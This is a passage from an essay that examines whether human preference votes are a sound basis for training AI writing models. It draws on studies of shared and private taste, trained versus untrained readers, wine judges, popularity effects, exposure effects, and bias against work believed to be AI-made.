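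*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied what models write by themselves. It introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of realistic open-ended requests with human preference ratings. It reported that a model tends to repeat itself when given the same request many times, and that different models give similar answers. In the best-known example, models' responses to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two clusters.

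That example hasn't held up well. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) plotted the metaphors, ran two kinds of statistical analysis on them, and had a language model label what each one compared time to. The results of all these methods contradicted the claim that the metaphors form two clusters.

They also criticize the baseline, which was the similarity between responses to unrelated requests. Suppose two models' metaphors about time score 0.8 on a similarity scale, and answers to unrelated requests score 0.1. Much of that gap could arise because any two metaphors about time share a subject and a form. If metaphors by two different people scored 0.7, only the remaining 0.1 of the gap would show that models are more alike than people. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that answering the same request explains much of the reported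 sameness but not all of it, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

*Artificial Hivemind* had called for fixing the problem by changing how models are trained. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity. This is encouraging, since it takes much less compute than retraining, but measured diversity can also rise because a model has started writing nonsense.

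Whether variety lowers quality depends on what the model varies. Suppose one model always writes a plain ending and another writes the plain ending half the time and an ornate one half the time. If readers prefer the plain ending 55 to 45 and split evenly between identical endings, the first model wins 52.5% of the votes, so the second loses little by varying. A third model writes the plain ending four times in five and an unrelated page from a washing-machine manual otherwise. The first model beats it with about 60% of the votes. A developer who wants variety should therefore look for it among works that good judges accept, and report quality and diversity together.

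### When taste and training shape each other

Variety matters more if people's taste depends on what they read. Developers train a model on readers' votes, and the model's writing then makes up more of what people read. Readers' taste shifts towards that writing, and their next votes are used to train the next model. One style's small initial lead over another could then grow without either style getting any better.

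A toy calculation shows how, using the hundred readers and the training method described at the start, with β at 0.1. Each round begins with a model that writes the two endings equally often. Suppose that after each round the share of readers who prefer the plain ending moves a tenth of the way towards the share of plain endings they have been reading.

| Round | Readers who prefer plain | Plain endings the model writes |
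|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 88% |
| 2 | 58% | 97% |
| 3 | 62% | 99% |
| 6 | 72% | almost 100% |

A developer who saw only the votes would think the first model had been right about what readers like. If β were 1, the model would match the vote and the readers' taste would not change. The loop in this example depends on training that exaggerates the majority's preference, so a developer can weaken the loop by reducing that exaggeration.

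Parts of this story have good support. The exaggeration follows from the mathematics of the training, and Doshi and Hauser found that stories people wrote with AI help were more alike. But the tenth is an invented figure, and the claim that reading AI prose makes people more likely to vote for it is conjecture. Familiarity can make people like things more (a later section covers the evidence), but readers might also tire of plain endings and start voting for ornate ones, which would push the training in the opposite direction.

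An experiment could test this by giving one randomly chosen group of readers mostly one model's stories for several months and another group a wide mixture. Both groups would then vote on new, unlabelled pairs. If the first group had moved towards the model's style, the size of the shift would replace the invented tenth. The developer could also keep collecting votes from people who read little AI writing, and check whether those votes were drifting away from everyone else's.

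Even a measured shift in taste wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong, because people's tastes have always changed with what they read. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system built to satisfy current preferences may manipulate them, but admit it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. They mention someone who practises an art to appreciate it better, and people whose preferences adapt to whatever is available. A reader who came to love plain endings after comparing many styles would be like the first, and a reader who had hardly seen any other kind would be more like the second, but their votes would look the same in the data.

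## How far people agree, and whether trained judges agree more

Votes also don't show whether a preference will last. Of the 45 readers who chose the ornate ending, some may have a lasting love of rich prose, while others may have been tired that evening and would choose the plain ending tomorrow. A developer who wants to serve each reader's taste needs to tell the two groups apart.

Psychologists study how far people agree by dividing the variation in their ratings into parts. Suppose many readers score many stories from one to seven. Some stories do well with nearly everyone, and that part of the variation is shared taste. Ann may score certain stories higher than other people do, even allowing for her usual generosity. If she does so every time she reads them, that part is private taste. The part that changes from one reading to the next is noise, which includes moods, lapses of attention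 and misclicks.

Researchers can't separate private taste from noise with a single round of ratings. If Ann rates the ornate ending two points lower than expected, she may dislike ornate prose, or she may have been hungry when she rated it. Researchers therefore have to ask her again, after long enough that she won't just remember her first answer.

### Why people can barely agree and still produce a reliable average

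Suppose shared taste has a variance of 0.2, private taste 0.3 and noise 0.5. (Variance is the standard measure of spread, and differences in leniency are left out here.) Two readers have only the shared part in common, so the correlation between their ratings is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.3+0.5} = 0.2$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. One reader's ratings on two occasions also have her private taste in common, so they correlate at 0.5. Of that stable half, 0.3 is private, which means that 60% of her stable taste is peculiar to her.

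A correlation of 0.2 sounds close to chaos. But when a developer averages the ratings of 50 readers, their private tastes and their noise mostly cancel out, and the reliability of the average is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8/50} \approx 0.93$$

Reliability here is the expected correlation between this average and the average of 50 other readers. Two such polls would therefore put the stories in nearly the same order, although any two readers hardly agree. Agreement between the polls does not mean that the readers share one taste.

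The same numbers show how well a developer could predict a reader's vote between two stories picked at random, if all three parts follow bell curves:

| What the developer knows | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| How one other reader voted | 56% |
| The average rating from a vast number of readers | 65% |
| How the same reader voted last time | 67% |
| The reader's own stable taste, shared and private | 75% |

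Even a reward model that had learned the shared taste perfectly would be wrong about this reader a third of the time. Learning her private taste would help, but no model could be right about her more than 75% of the time, because the remaining variation in her judgments is noise.

These proportions depend heavily on which stories the readers rate. Suppose the developer adds washing-machine manuals and other texts that almost every reader would rate low, until the shared variance rises from 0.2 to 1.2. Two readers' ratings now correlate at 0.6, and private taste makes up only 20% of stable taste, even though nobody's taste has changed. So there is no single answer to how much taste people share, and a percentage means little without a description of what people were rating.

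### Faces, landscapes and paintings

The psychologist Hönekopp introduced this way of dividing up ratings in 2006 to study facial attractiveness. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at average ratings, which made attractiveness seem like something people agree about. Hönekopp found that private and shared taste contributed about equally to the ratings. He also warned that a set of very similar faces would exaggerate the share of private taste, for the same reason that adding the manuals reduces it.

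Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied his method to art. They asked 95 young women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 male faces and 100 little-known abstract paintings, and to rate them all again a week later. About half of the women rated by their own taste, and their ratings varied for these reasons:

| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
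|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 16% | 45% |
| Private taste | 47% | 26% |
| Leniency | 13% | 10% |
| Noise and changes between sessions | 24% | 20% |

Private taste accounted for 74% of stable taste in paintings and 36% in faces, leaving leniency aside. If leniency counts as taste, because some people may like paintings more than others do, the figures are 79% and 44%.

Across the whole study, a woman's two ratings of the same painting correlated at 0.71, not far below the 0.80 for faces, so the women weren't rating the paintings at random. But two different women's ratings of the paintings correlated at only about 0.2, while the reliability of the group's average was 0.92. The last two figures almost exactly match those in the invented example.

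Leder and colleagues asked the other women to guess what people in general would like. The average guesses correlated almost perfectly with the first group's own ratings for faces (0.98), but less closely for paintings (0.64). A developer who tries to avoid raters' personal quirks by asking them to predict the public's taste in art may therefore get a rather different ranking from the public's own.

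Agreement varies among other kinds of picture too. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*, compared five kinds. One measure of agreement is the correlation between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's, which comes out higher than a correlation between two individuals because the average contains less noise. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated it from the published data:

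| Pictures of | Correlation with everyone else's average |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 |
| Interiors of buildings | 0.40 |
| Exteriors of buildings | 0.38 |
| Artworks | 0.31 |

Each person's judgements were about equally consistent for every kind of picture, so greater noise doesn't explain the lower agreement about art and architecture. In a second experiment, Vessel and colleagues had the same people judge landscapes and building exteriors, and again found more agreement about the landscapes. They suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everybody's daily life in similar ways, whereas most people have no practical reason to respond to a painting as others do. *Beautiful nature* (2018), the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' announcement of the results, overstated the disagreement by saying that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's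 least favourite. A correlation of 0.31 is low but above zero, so a painting that one person loves is somewhat more likely than average to please someone else.

It isn't clear that how much people agree depends on whether something is natural or cultural. Bruder and colleagues tested this idea by recording 22 trained singers performing the same tunes as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias, and speaking the words to an adult and to a baby. Since every known culture seems to have lullabies, they predicted that their 62 listeners would agree most about lullabies and least about opera. The listeners did agree more about lullabies (0.51) than about pop (0.40), but they agreed almost as much about opera (0.49). They agreed most about baby talk (0.54), apparently because most of them disliked it. Depending on the style, between 59% and 75% of stable taste was private to the individual listener.

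Bruder and colleagues also found that listeners with more musical experience agreed more with the rest of the group about singing, but not about speech. If they had just been more careful with the rating scale, they should have agreed more about speech as well. Experience therefore seems to make people agree more about the art they have experience of. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis of one small sample, though, and the listeners' experience was of music rather than of judging it.

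### Trained and untrained readers of prose

The best evidence about trained judges of writing comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers asked three AI models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of a given author. The 50 authors included Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024 and long since surpassed by newer ones.

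In the first condition, the models worked from instructions and examples. In the second, which covered 30 of the authors, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of the author it was to imitate. Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 people with MFA training in creative writing and 516 college-educated people without it.

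Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The ratio here is the odds that a reader picks the AI passage divided by the odds that she picks the human one, so 1 means no preference. These ratios make a preference look stronger than percentages do. If readers pick the AI passage 70% of the time, the odds are 7/3 for the AI passage and 3/7 for the human one, so the ratio is about 5.4.

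| Better written? | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers | 0.13 (about 27% chose AI) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | 1.82 (about 57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

So the two groups disagreed about the first kind of AI writing and agreed, to different degrees, about the second. On closeness to the author's style, the trained readers' odds ratio went from 0.16 to 8.16 and the general readers' from 1.06 to 16.65. (In a companion paper, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, put the trained readers' choices somewhat further apart, with 17% for AI in the first condition and 62% in the second.)

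The result shows that trained readers, who preferred human prose in the first condition, don't always prefer it. But the passages were short, and imitating a famous author suits a model trained on everything the author wrote, so the result doesn't show that these models could have written a better novel than the graduates.

The readers also differed in how far they agreed among themselves. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

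$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

In the first condition, the kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the others. In the second condition, it was 0.67 and 0.12. If readers pick each kind of passage half the time, two of them will agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so a kappa of 0.41 means they agree on about 70% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.08 means they agree on 54%.

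Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' low agreement to diverse tastes, but hasty reading could also explain it. Telling the two apart would require the same readers to vote again on the same pairs. The trained readers' figures are more informative, because people can't on average agree with one another more than with themselves. If two trained readers' choices match with a kappa of 0.67, noise can account for at most about a third of the variation in their choices. For the general readers, noise could account for up to about 90%.

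The general readers had a clear preference as a group, even though they agreed little with one another. If kappa is treated as a correlation, the average of about 13 trained readers or 104 general readers would have a reliability of 0.90 in the first condition. But the two groups had opposite average preferences in that condition, so a developer with enough readers of each kind would get two reliable measurements that contradicted each other, and couldn't use trained readers just to get the same result with fewer people.

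### Perception or shared schooling

Hume would expect practised critics to agree more than other people, because they notice more. But graduates of similar writing programmes might also agree because their teachers taught them to like the same things.

Some evidence suggests that the trained readers noticed more. In the first condition, an AI detector recognized 97% of the model's passages, and the more machine-like it rated a passage, the less likely trained readers were to choose it. General readers showed no such aversion. The researchers estimated that clichés explained about 16% of the trained readers' reaction. Someone who has read a great deal can recognize a worn-out phrase, which is the benefit Hume expected from comparison.

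Trained and untrained judges also gave different reasons. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that untrained judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, or said that it moved them without explaining how. The trained judges wrote about narrative voice, the inner life of the characters and particular choices of image and syntax. Writing programmes also teach people how to give reasons, so a longer list of reasons doesn't prove better perception. But another reader can check reasons that point to something on the page.

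Kappa rose after fine-tuning, which means the trained readers agreed with one another more than before. In the first condition, they could have agreed just because they all recognized and disliked the models' usual style. After fine-tuning, the detector flagged only 3% of the AI passages, and the trained readers as a group split fairly evenly between AI and human prose. They must therefore have been responding to something in the individual passages, sometimes agreeing that the AI passage was better and sometimes that the human one was.

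Shared schooling could still explain what they responded to. All 28 lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35, and all but one had taken or were taking an MFA, mostly at a handful of well-known programmes. They had also written the human passages, although nobody judged their own. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who traced how American writing programmes went from teaching "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the following decades. Such a large change in the advice is somewhat easier to explain if "good" partly means what one's teachers admired than if good prose is simply there for trained people to see.

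Some evidence suggests that surroundings shape agreement about art more generally. According to *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*, a study of twins, how closely a person's taste in abstract images matches the typical taste seems to depend on environment, including the environment twins share, and not on genes. This shows that a common background can affect how far people's verdicts match, though growing up in the same home isn't the same as attending the same writing programme.

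Both explanations could be true, because schooling may be how people learn to perceive. Radiologists also learn from teachers what to look for in an X-ray, but a later operation can show whether a shadow was a tumour. Prose has no such check, but a developer could recruit experienced readers from traditions that have had little contact with one another, such as Korean editors, Nigerian novelists and American MFA graduates who all read English well. If readers agreed within their own group but not across groups, schooling would be the better explanation. If all the groups agreed about the same passages, their different teachers would be unlikely to be the reason. The developer should also test students before and after they enter a programme, because people who apply to study writing may already have unusual tastes.

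Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained readers after telling them that they had preferred passages by an AI. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognize good writing, and some decided that what matters about writing is the process and intention behind it. A follower of Hume should resist the loss of confidence, because learning who wrote a passage doesn't show that one misread it.

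### Professional designers

Agreement among professionals may also depend on what they are judging. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 judgments from 28 professionals in 13 countries. The professionals compared AI-made advertising images, brand images, product videos, landing pages and desktop apps. They also scored each for how well it followed the request, how usable it was and how good it looked, and explained their choices. Most of the researchers work at Contra, which runs Contra Labs' expert panels, so they have a commercial interest in showing that professionals' judgments are valuable.

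Hopkins and colleagues conclude that professionals agree on technical matters but differ on aesthetic direction. They agreed when text was illegible or a layout didn't guide the eye, and they agreed more about whether an output followed the request than about how it looked. One reviewer praised an advertising image's "editorial and stylish" look, while another thought the image looked cheap. The researchers advise developers to make models reliable where professionals agree and adjustable where they don't.

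The advice is sensible, but the evidence for a clean division is weaker than it looks from the total of 15,000 judgments. Only about five people judged each kind of work. The researchers measured agreement about rankings with Kendall's *W*, which runs from zero to one and would average 0.2 for five people ranking at random. For advertising images, *W* rose from 0.35 at the early ideas stage to 0.55 at the final refinement stage, but for landing pages it fell from 0.48 to 0.33.

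The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each model at each stage of each kind of work. An alpha of zero means chance agreement and one means perfect agreement. Only four of the 60 values were above 0.5, and twelve were below zero. Hopkins and colleagues are right that developers shouldn't assume disagreement is error, but some of what they call taste may be noise, because nobody appears to have judged the same work twice.

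Agreement about landing pages fell because the pages became closer in quality, and people agree less about works of similar quality, as with Hönekopp's faces. By the final stage, all four models were producing competent pages, with average scores between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5. The professionals themselves explained their later choices by personal preference. As models improve, developers should therefore expect professional judges to disagree more often, even if the judges' standards stay the same.

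*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* includes a case where there is plainly something to get right. When people rated the gender of unfamiliar faces, their ratings matched their own earlier ones at 0.87 and one another's at 0.79, so hardly any of the variation was personal to the rater. When they rated how dominant the faces looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Having the designers judge the same items twice would show whether their technical verdicts resemble the gender ratings, as Hopkins and colleagues would predict.

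### Wine judges who disagree with themselves

Expert judges can be inconsistent when they score the same wine more than once. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted 30 wines, not knowing that three of the glasses came from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored all three glasses within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze medal to a gold. By his analysis, the awards depended on the wine alone in only about half of the panels.

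A year later, in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009), he proposed a pass mark for judges of 0.7 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more than small ones. Fewer than 30% of the judges in his own study and an Australian one would have passed.

This makes a title a poor reason to hire a judge, but it is less clear that wine experts can't taste. The South China Morning Post's *Wine tasting* describes research by John Hayes of Pennsylvania State University, who found that 110 wine experts were more sensitive to taste than 220 ordinary consumers. A person could notice faint flavours and still score wines inconsistently, especially after twenty-nine other glasses. Hodgson's judges were also more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked, so they may have been better at finding faults than at ranking good wines, which would fit the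 pattern the designers reported.

Noise is also easier to fix than a shared bias. In a 15-year study of 571 wine professionals, pooling the scores of three tasters made the results for red wines more consistent, according to a UC Davis summary. But averaging scores wouldn't show whether the judges differ in taste. In *The preferences and prejudices of Australian wine critics*, the scores of four critics for 258 wines had an average correlation of 0.435. Those critics can't have been very erratic, or their scores would have correlated less, but the figure leaves a good deal of room for both private taste and noise.

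Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, treats agreement with oneself and agreement with other judges as two requirements of expertise. The first seems right, because a judge who gives the same bottle a bronze one time and a gold another tells the competition very little about the wine. The second is more doubtful, because two judges who each score consistently may differ only in temperament, a difference Hume called blameless. Requiring them to agree would exclude a judge with unusual but consistent taste along with the careless ones.

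Training also seems to affect what people enjoy in wine. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 6,000 blind tastings. More than 500 people took part, and the wines cost between $1.65 and $150, according to *Do expensive wines taste better?* (2008) on Jancis Robinson's wine site. When people didn't know the price, they enjoyed expensive wines slightly less on average. People with wine training enjoyed them about as much as cheaper wines, or slightly more.

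The result shows that price is a poor guide to what an untrained person will enjoy. Some people take it to show that fine wine is a fraud, but price also reflects scarcity and reputation, so it was never a good measure of quality. It matters more here that trained and untrained people gave different average verdicts on the same wines, as happened with the prose. Again, this could mean either that the trained tasters had learned to notice what makes better wine better, or that they had learned to like the style that expensive producers aim for.

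### What the rival views can claim

Even when voters hardly agree, a large enough crowd gives nearly the same answer each time, so people who want models to learn from votes can claim that the votes contain useful information. But that answer describes the crowd as a whole, and individuals' tastes can differ from it. In abstract art, where three-quarters of stable taste is specific to the individual, a system that gave everyone the most popular painting would often give people something they didn't much like.

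A follower of Hume can point out that the trained readers agreed much more than the others and could say more about why, as Hume's theory predicts. But 28 young Americans with similar educations aren't the critics of many ages and nations whose agreement he had in mind. The wine judges also show that a developer has to test the experts before trusting them. Giving each candidate some of the same pairs twice would be an easy way to start.

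The differences between trained and untrained people give some support to those who appeal to what people would like with more experience, but the evidence is incomplete because none of these studies followed the same people through their training. The figures for paintings are good news for Nehamas, who feared uniform taste.

Much of how people rate works is both private and stable, which may seem to support relativism. A personal score for each reader would capture something real about her, at least for works of similar quality. But calling this part "taste" assumes that it isn't error. A colour-blind man sorts berries in the same unusual way every time, and the calculation would record his errors as private taste. A realist can say the same about a reader who never notices muddled imagery. Repeating the ratings shows that a reader's disagreement with others will last. A developer needs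 further evidence, such as a planted flaw that the reader fails to find, before treating the disagreement as a mistake.

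## What moves verdicts apart from the work

Averaging verdicts reduces the effect of random lapses like those of the wine judges, but not the effect of circumstances that push nearly everyone's verdict in the same direction. Such circumstances are a problem for anyone who wants to learn from people's responses, whether those of ordinary voters or of Hume's critics.

### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

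A hit song's history happens only once, so it is hard to tell how much of its success was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running several histories at the same time. They offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers and young adults. Participants chose a song from a menu, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it for free.

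A fifth of the participants, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. In the first experiment, everyone saw the songs in a random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw them ranked by downloads, which made popularity much more noticeable.

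In every world, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than in the independent group. Which songs became hits also varied from world to world. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so chance differences in who was in each world can't explain the variation. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Watts later cited "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

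Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. By that measure, better songs did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Neither a realist nor Hume would treat the votes of a young crowd that couldn't see the counts as a measure of quality. But the experiment shows that votes people cast after seeing other people's votes are a poor record of what they would have chosen alone. This matters most to someone who thinks votes determine what is good, because the same crowd, offered the same songs, would have reached a different verdict in another world.

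The experiment doesn't show that the counts changed how the songs sounded to people. The median participant listened to only one of the 48 songs, so a song with a high count may have gained mainly because more people tried it. A reader who has to read both endings before voting can't be influenced that way, though she may still be reluctant to disagree with a majority.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, inverted the songs' popularity ranking and showed participants the false counts. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

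### Seeing a painting again

Familiarity also affects verdicts. People come to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even if they don't remember the encounters. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect.

The psychologist Cutting (2003) thought this effect helps keep famous paintings famous. He chose 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, matching each pair by artist, period and subject. He and an assistant then searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of these pictures in 980 books. He used the number of reproductions as a rough measure of how often people had seen each picture. When 166 students chose between the pictures in each pair, they preferred the more widely reproduced one 59% of the time, although they said they recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures.

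Students may prefer the more widely reproduced pictures because those pictures are better, which could also be why publishers reproduce them more often. Against this, Cutting reports that children aged six to nine chose the more widely reproduced picture only 51% of the time, on pairs where students chose it 59% of the time. The children weren't choosing at random, because the different age groups largely agreed with one another. They seemed to like bright colours. But if good taste takes practice, we would expect children to miss quality, so this result is also consistent with the students having recognised the better pictures.

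His other experiment is harder to explain by quality. During 21 meetings of a course on perception, he showed students single pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term they saw the rarer picture of each pair four times and the more common one once. At the end, 116 students chose between the pictures in each pair and preferred the more common one 48% of the time, compared with 57% in a similar class that hadn't seen the pictures in lectures. Showing a picture in a lecture doesn't make it better, so at least this nine-point difference had nothing to do with merit.

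Cutting concludes that exposure alone explains all his results. He assumes that famous works deserve their place, but suspects that many forgotten ones deserve it just as much. His conclusion goes too far, because quality could still explain part of the original preference and why publishers chose those pictures. Still, a nine-point shift would be enough to turn the plain ending's 55–45 win into a 46–54 loss.

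The result also adds to doubts about the test of time, since a painting may stay popular partly because museums and publishers keep showing it.

The philosopher Bence Nanay replies that Cutting showed only that people come to like the particular pictures they have seen, not that seeing many Monets makes them like Impressionism or a Monet they have never seen. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophical paper that is sceptical about fine distinctions of merit, answers that Cutting's claim about the canon needed only liking for single famous works. That seems right, but Nanay's point matters for AI writing. A model's readers rarely see the same story twice, so the worry is that reading AI prose makes them like the whole style and vote for more of it. Cutting's experiments don't show that this happens.

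### Does bad art get worse?

If exposure simply increases liking, it should do so for good and bad pictures alike. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) tested this. The good paintings were landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter, and the bad ones were by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". Over a semester, students saw 48 Kinkades and 12 Millais paintings, some once and some five times, and rated how much they liked each on a ten-point scale. A control group saw every painting only once.

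| Painter | Average liking in the control group | Average liking after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.80 | 4.92 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 |

Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. They think looking again gives people more chances to see what is in a picture, so people find more to like in a good one and notice what is wrong with a bad one. This fits Hume's remark that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon palls. The students in the control group did like the Kinkades significantly more than the Millais paintings.

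But the evidence for this explanation is weak. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* points out that only the fall for Kinkade was statistically significant, so the rise for Millais could easily have been chance. The claim about quality depends most on a difference between the effects of exposure for the two painters, and the researchers found no significant one. When they compared pictures the same students had seen once with pictures they had seen five times, the students liked the more familiar ones less for both painters, although the difference for Millais wasn't significant either.

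The experiment shows that repeated exposure can lower liking, which is a problem for the simplest version of Cutting's theory. But the students might have got bored, because they saw four times as many paintings by Kinkade as by Millais, and many of Kinkade's landscapes look alike. With only one painter on each side, any difference between the two could also explain the result. And the experimenters had decided in advance which painter was bad.

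When planning their follow-up, the researchers considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another source of bad art, but dropped him because his pictures grew on them. By their own test, this meant he wasn't bad. But if researchers exclude any painter whose work becomes more likeable with exposure, they can't find that exposure makes bad art more likeable, even if it does.

The press was less cautious. Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* (2013) reported that viewers increasingly "realized how terrible" Kinkade was, although they still rated him near the middle of the scale after repeated exposure. A better test would use dozens of painters, have independent critics rank them beforehand, and show the same number of pictures by each.

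### Juries and the order of play

Trained judges are open to such influences too. The economists Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied eleven piano contests held between 1952 and 1991 at the Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels. Twelve finalists play in each contest, two an evening, in an order drawn by lot. Pianists who played early in the week tended to rank lower, even though the draw has nothing to do with talent.

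One possible reason is familiarity again. Every finalist has to play a concerto written for that year's competition, and the jurors may enjoy it more after hearing it a few times. They might also hold back high marks at the start in case someone better comes along.

Ginsburgh and van Ours also used the draw to test whether a higher rank itself helps a pianist's career. Winners generally have better careers, but that could be because they are better pianists. The draw gave some pianists a higher rank by luck, and this alone improved their later success, measured by recordings and critics' opinions. As in the song experiment, an early accident became part of the evidence people later used to judge who was good.

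The psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay found in 2013 that what a jury sees may matter as much as what it hears. She took the top three finalists from each of ten international classical music competitions and asked people to pick the winner from clips of about six seconds. People who watched silent video were right nearly half the time, when they would have been right a third of the time by guessing. Those who only heard the sound did worse than guessing. This was true of professional musicians as well as novices, although nearly all the professionals said that sound mattered most.

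The study doesn't prove that the juries were judging by looks. The participants were guessing the jury's choice, and the jury had heard whole performances. Better musicians may also move with more assurance, in which case silent video would help people guess the winner even if the jury had judged only by sound. A competition could test this by having one jury listen from behind a screen while another watches the same performances.

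Order and sight probably matter so much in these competitions because every finalist is excellent. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* describes a similar effect of expectations. When food is slightly better or worse than people expected, they tend to taste what they expected, but they notice a large gap, which can even make a bad dish seem worse. According to the paper, people can tell a trained artist's still life from a beginner's but probably can't reliably tell a masterpiece from a merely good work. The songs fit this pattern, since the worst ones rarely became hits. This is a problem for developers because the outputs of competent models are mostly close in quality.

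### Believing that a machine made it

How much people like a work also correlates with who they think made it. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked which ones a human had made and which was their favourite. Half of the readers identified 60% or fewer correctly. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of the 9,152 people who named a favourite and judged whether a human had made it.

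People thought their favourite picture was human-made 77% of the time, while other people thought so of the same pictures 55% of the time. After allowing for how human each picture looked to everyone and how readily each person answered "human", the difference was 22.1 percentage points. It was positive for all 50 pictures and about the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4). People who looked for technical errors, such as badly drawn hands, did this too. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and four-fifths of those who did believed a human had made it.

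Poems show the same pattern. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Marklová, Vinš and colleagues cut 16 Czech poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza. Each of 126 Czech speakers read 16 stanzas, some from the original poems and some by the model. They guessed who wrote each one and rated how much they liked it from 0 to 4.

| Stanzas | Average liking |
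|---|---|
| Written by AI | 2.0 |
| Written by a human | 1.4 |
| Believed to be by AI | 1.0 |
| Believed to be by a human | 2.3 |

The readers liked the model's stanzas more, but they liked the ones they attributed to a model much less. They guessed correctly only 46% of the time.

Neither study shows whether belief affects liking or liking affects belief. A reader may enjoy a stanza less because she suspects a machine wrote it, or she may suspect a machine because she finds the stanza dull. Marklová and colleagues say they can't tell which happened, although elsewhere they write that participants "penalize texts if they think they are AI-generated", which assumes that belief affects liking. Chen and colleagues mention two other possibilities. Some other quality of a picture, such as a sense that someone meant something by it, could make it seem both better and more human, or people may just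 want their answers to be consistent.

An earlier poetry experiment, whose data Chen and colleagues reanalysed, used five poems by famous or living poets and five by ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers randomly told some participants that named poets had written all ten, and others that an AI program had. Participants who were told that poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale. Because the assignment was random, belief about authorship must have caused the difference, although the poets' names may have impressed people by themselves.

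Another 230 participants rated each poem without being told who wrote it, then guessed whether the author was a human or an AI. Each extra point of liking went with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of guessing "human". Participants also rated poems they thought a human wrote 0.89 points higher than poems they thought an AI wrote. This gap is close to the effect of the label, but belief may not have caused it, since liking a poem may have led people to guess that a human wrote it. To test that, researchers would have to change how much people enjoy a poem without changing the poem or hinting at its author.

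### Which of these influences are mistakes

Almost everyone would call it an error if the order of play affected a verdict, like the effect of the toothpaste in Sobel's ice-cream test. Whether it is also an error for the jury to be influenced by what it sees depends on what the prize is for. If the prize is for a recording, the jury shouldn't watch, but concert audiences do watch, and a pianist's gestures may be part of the performance.

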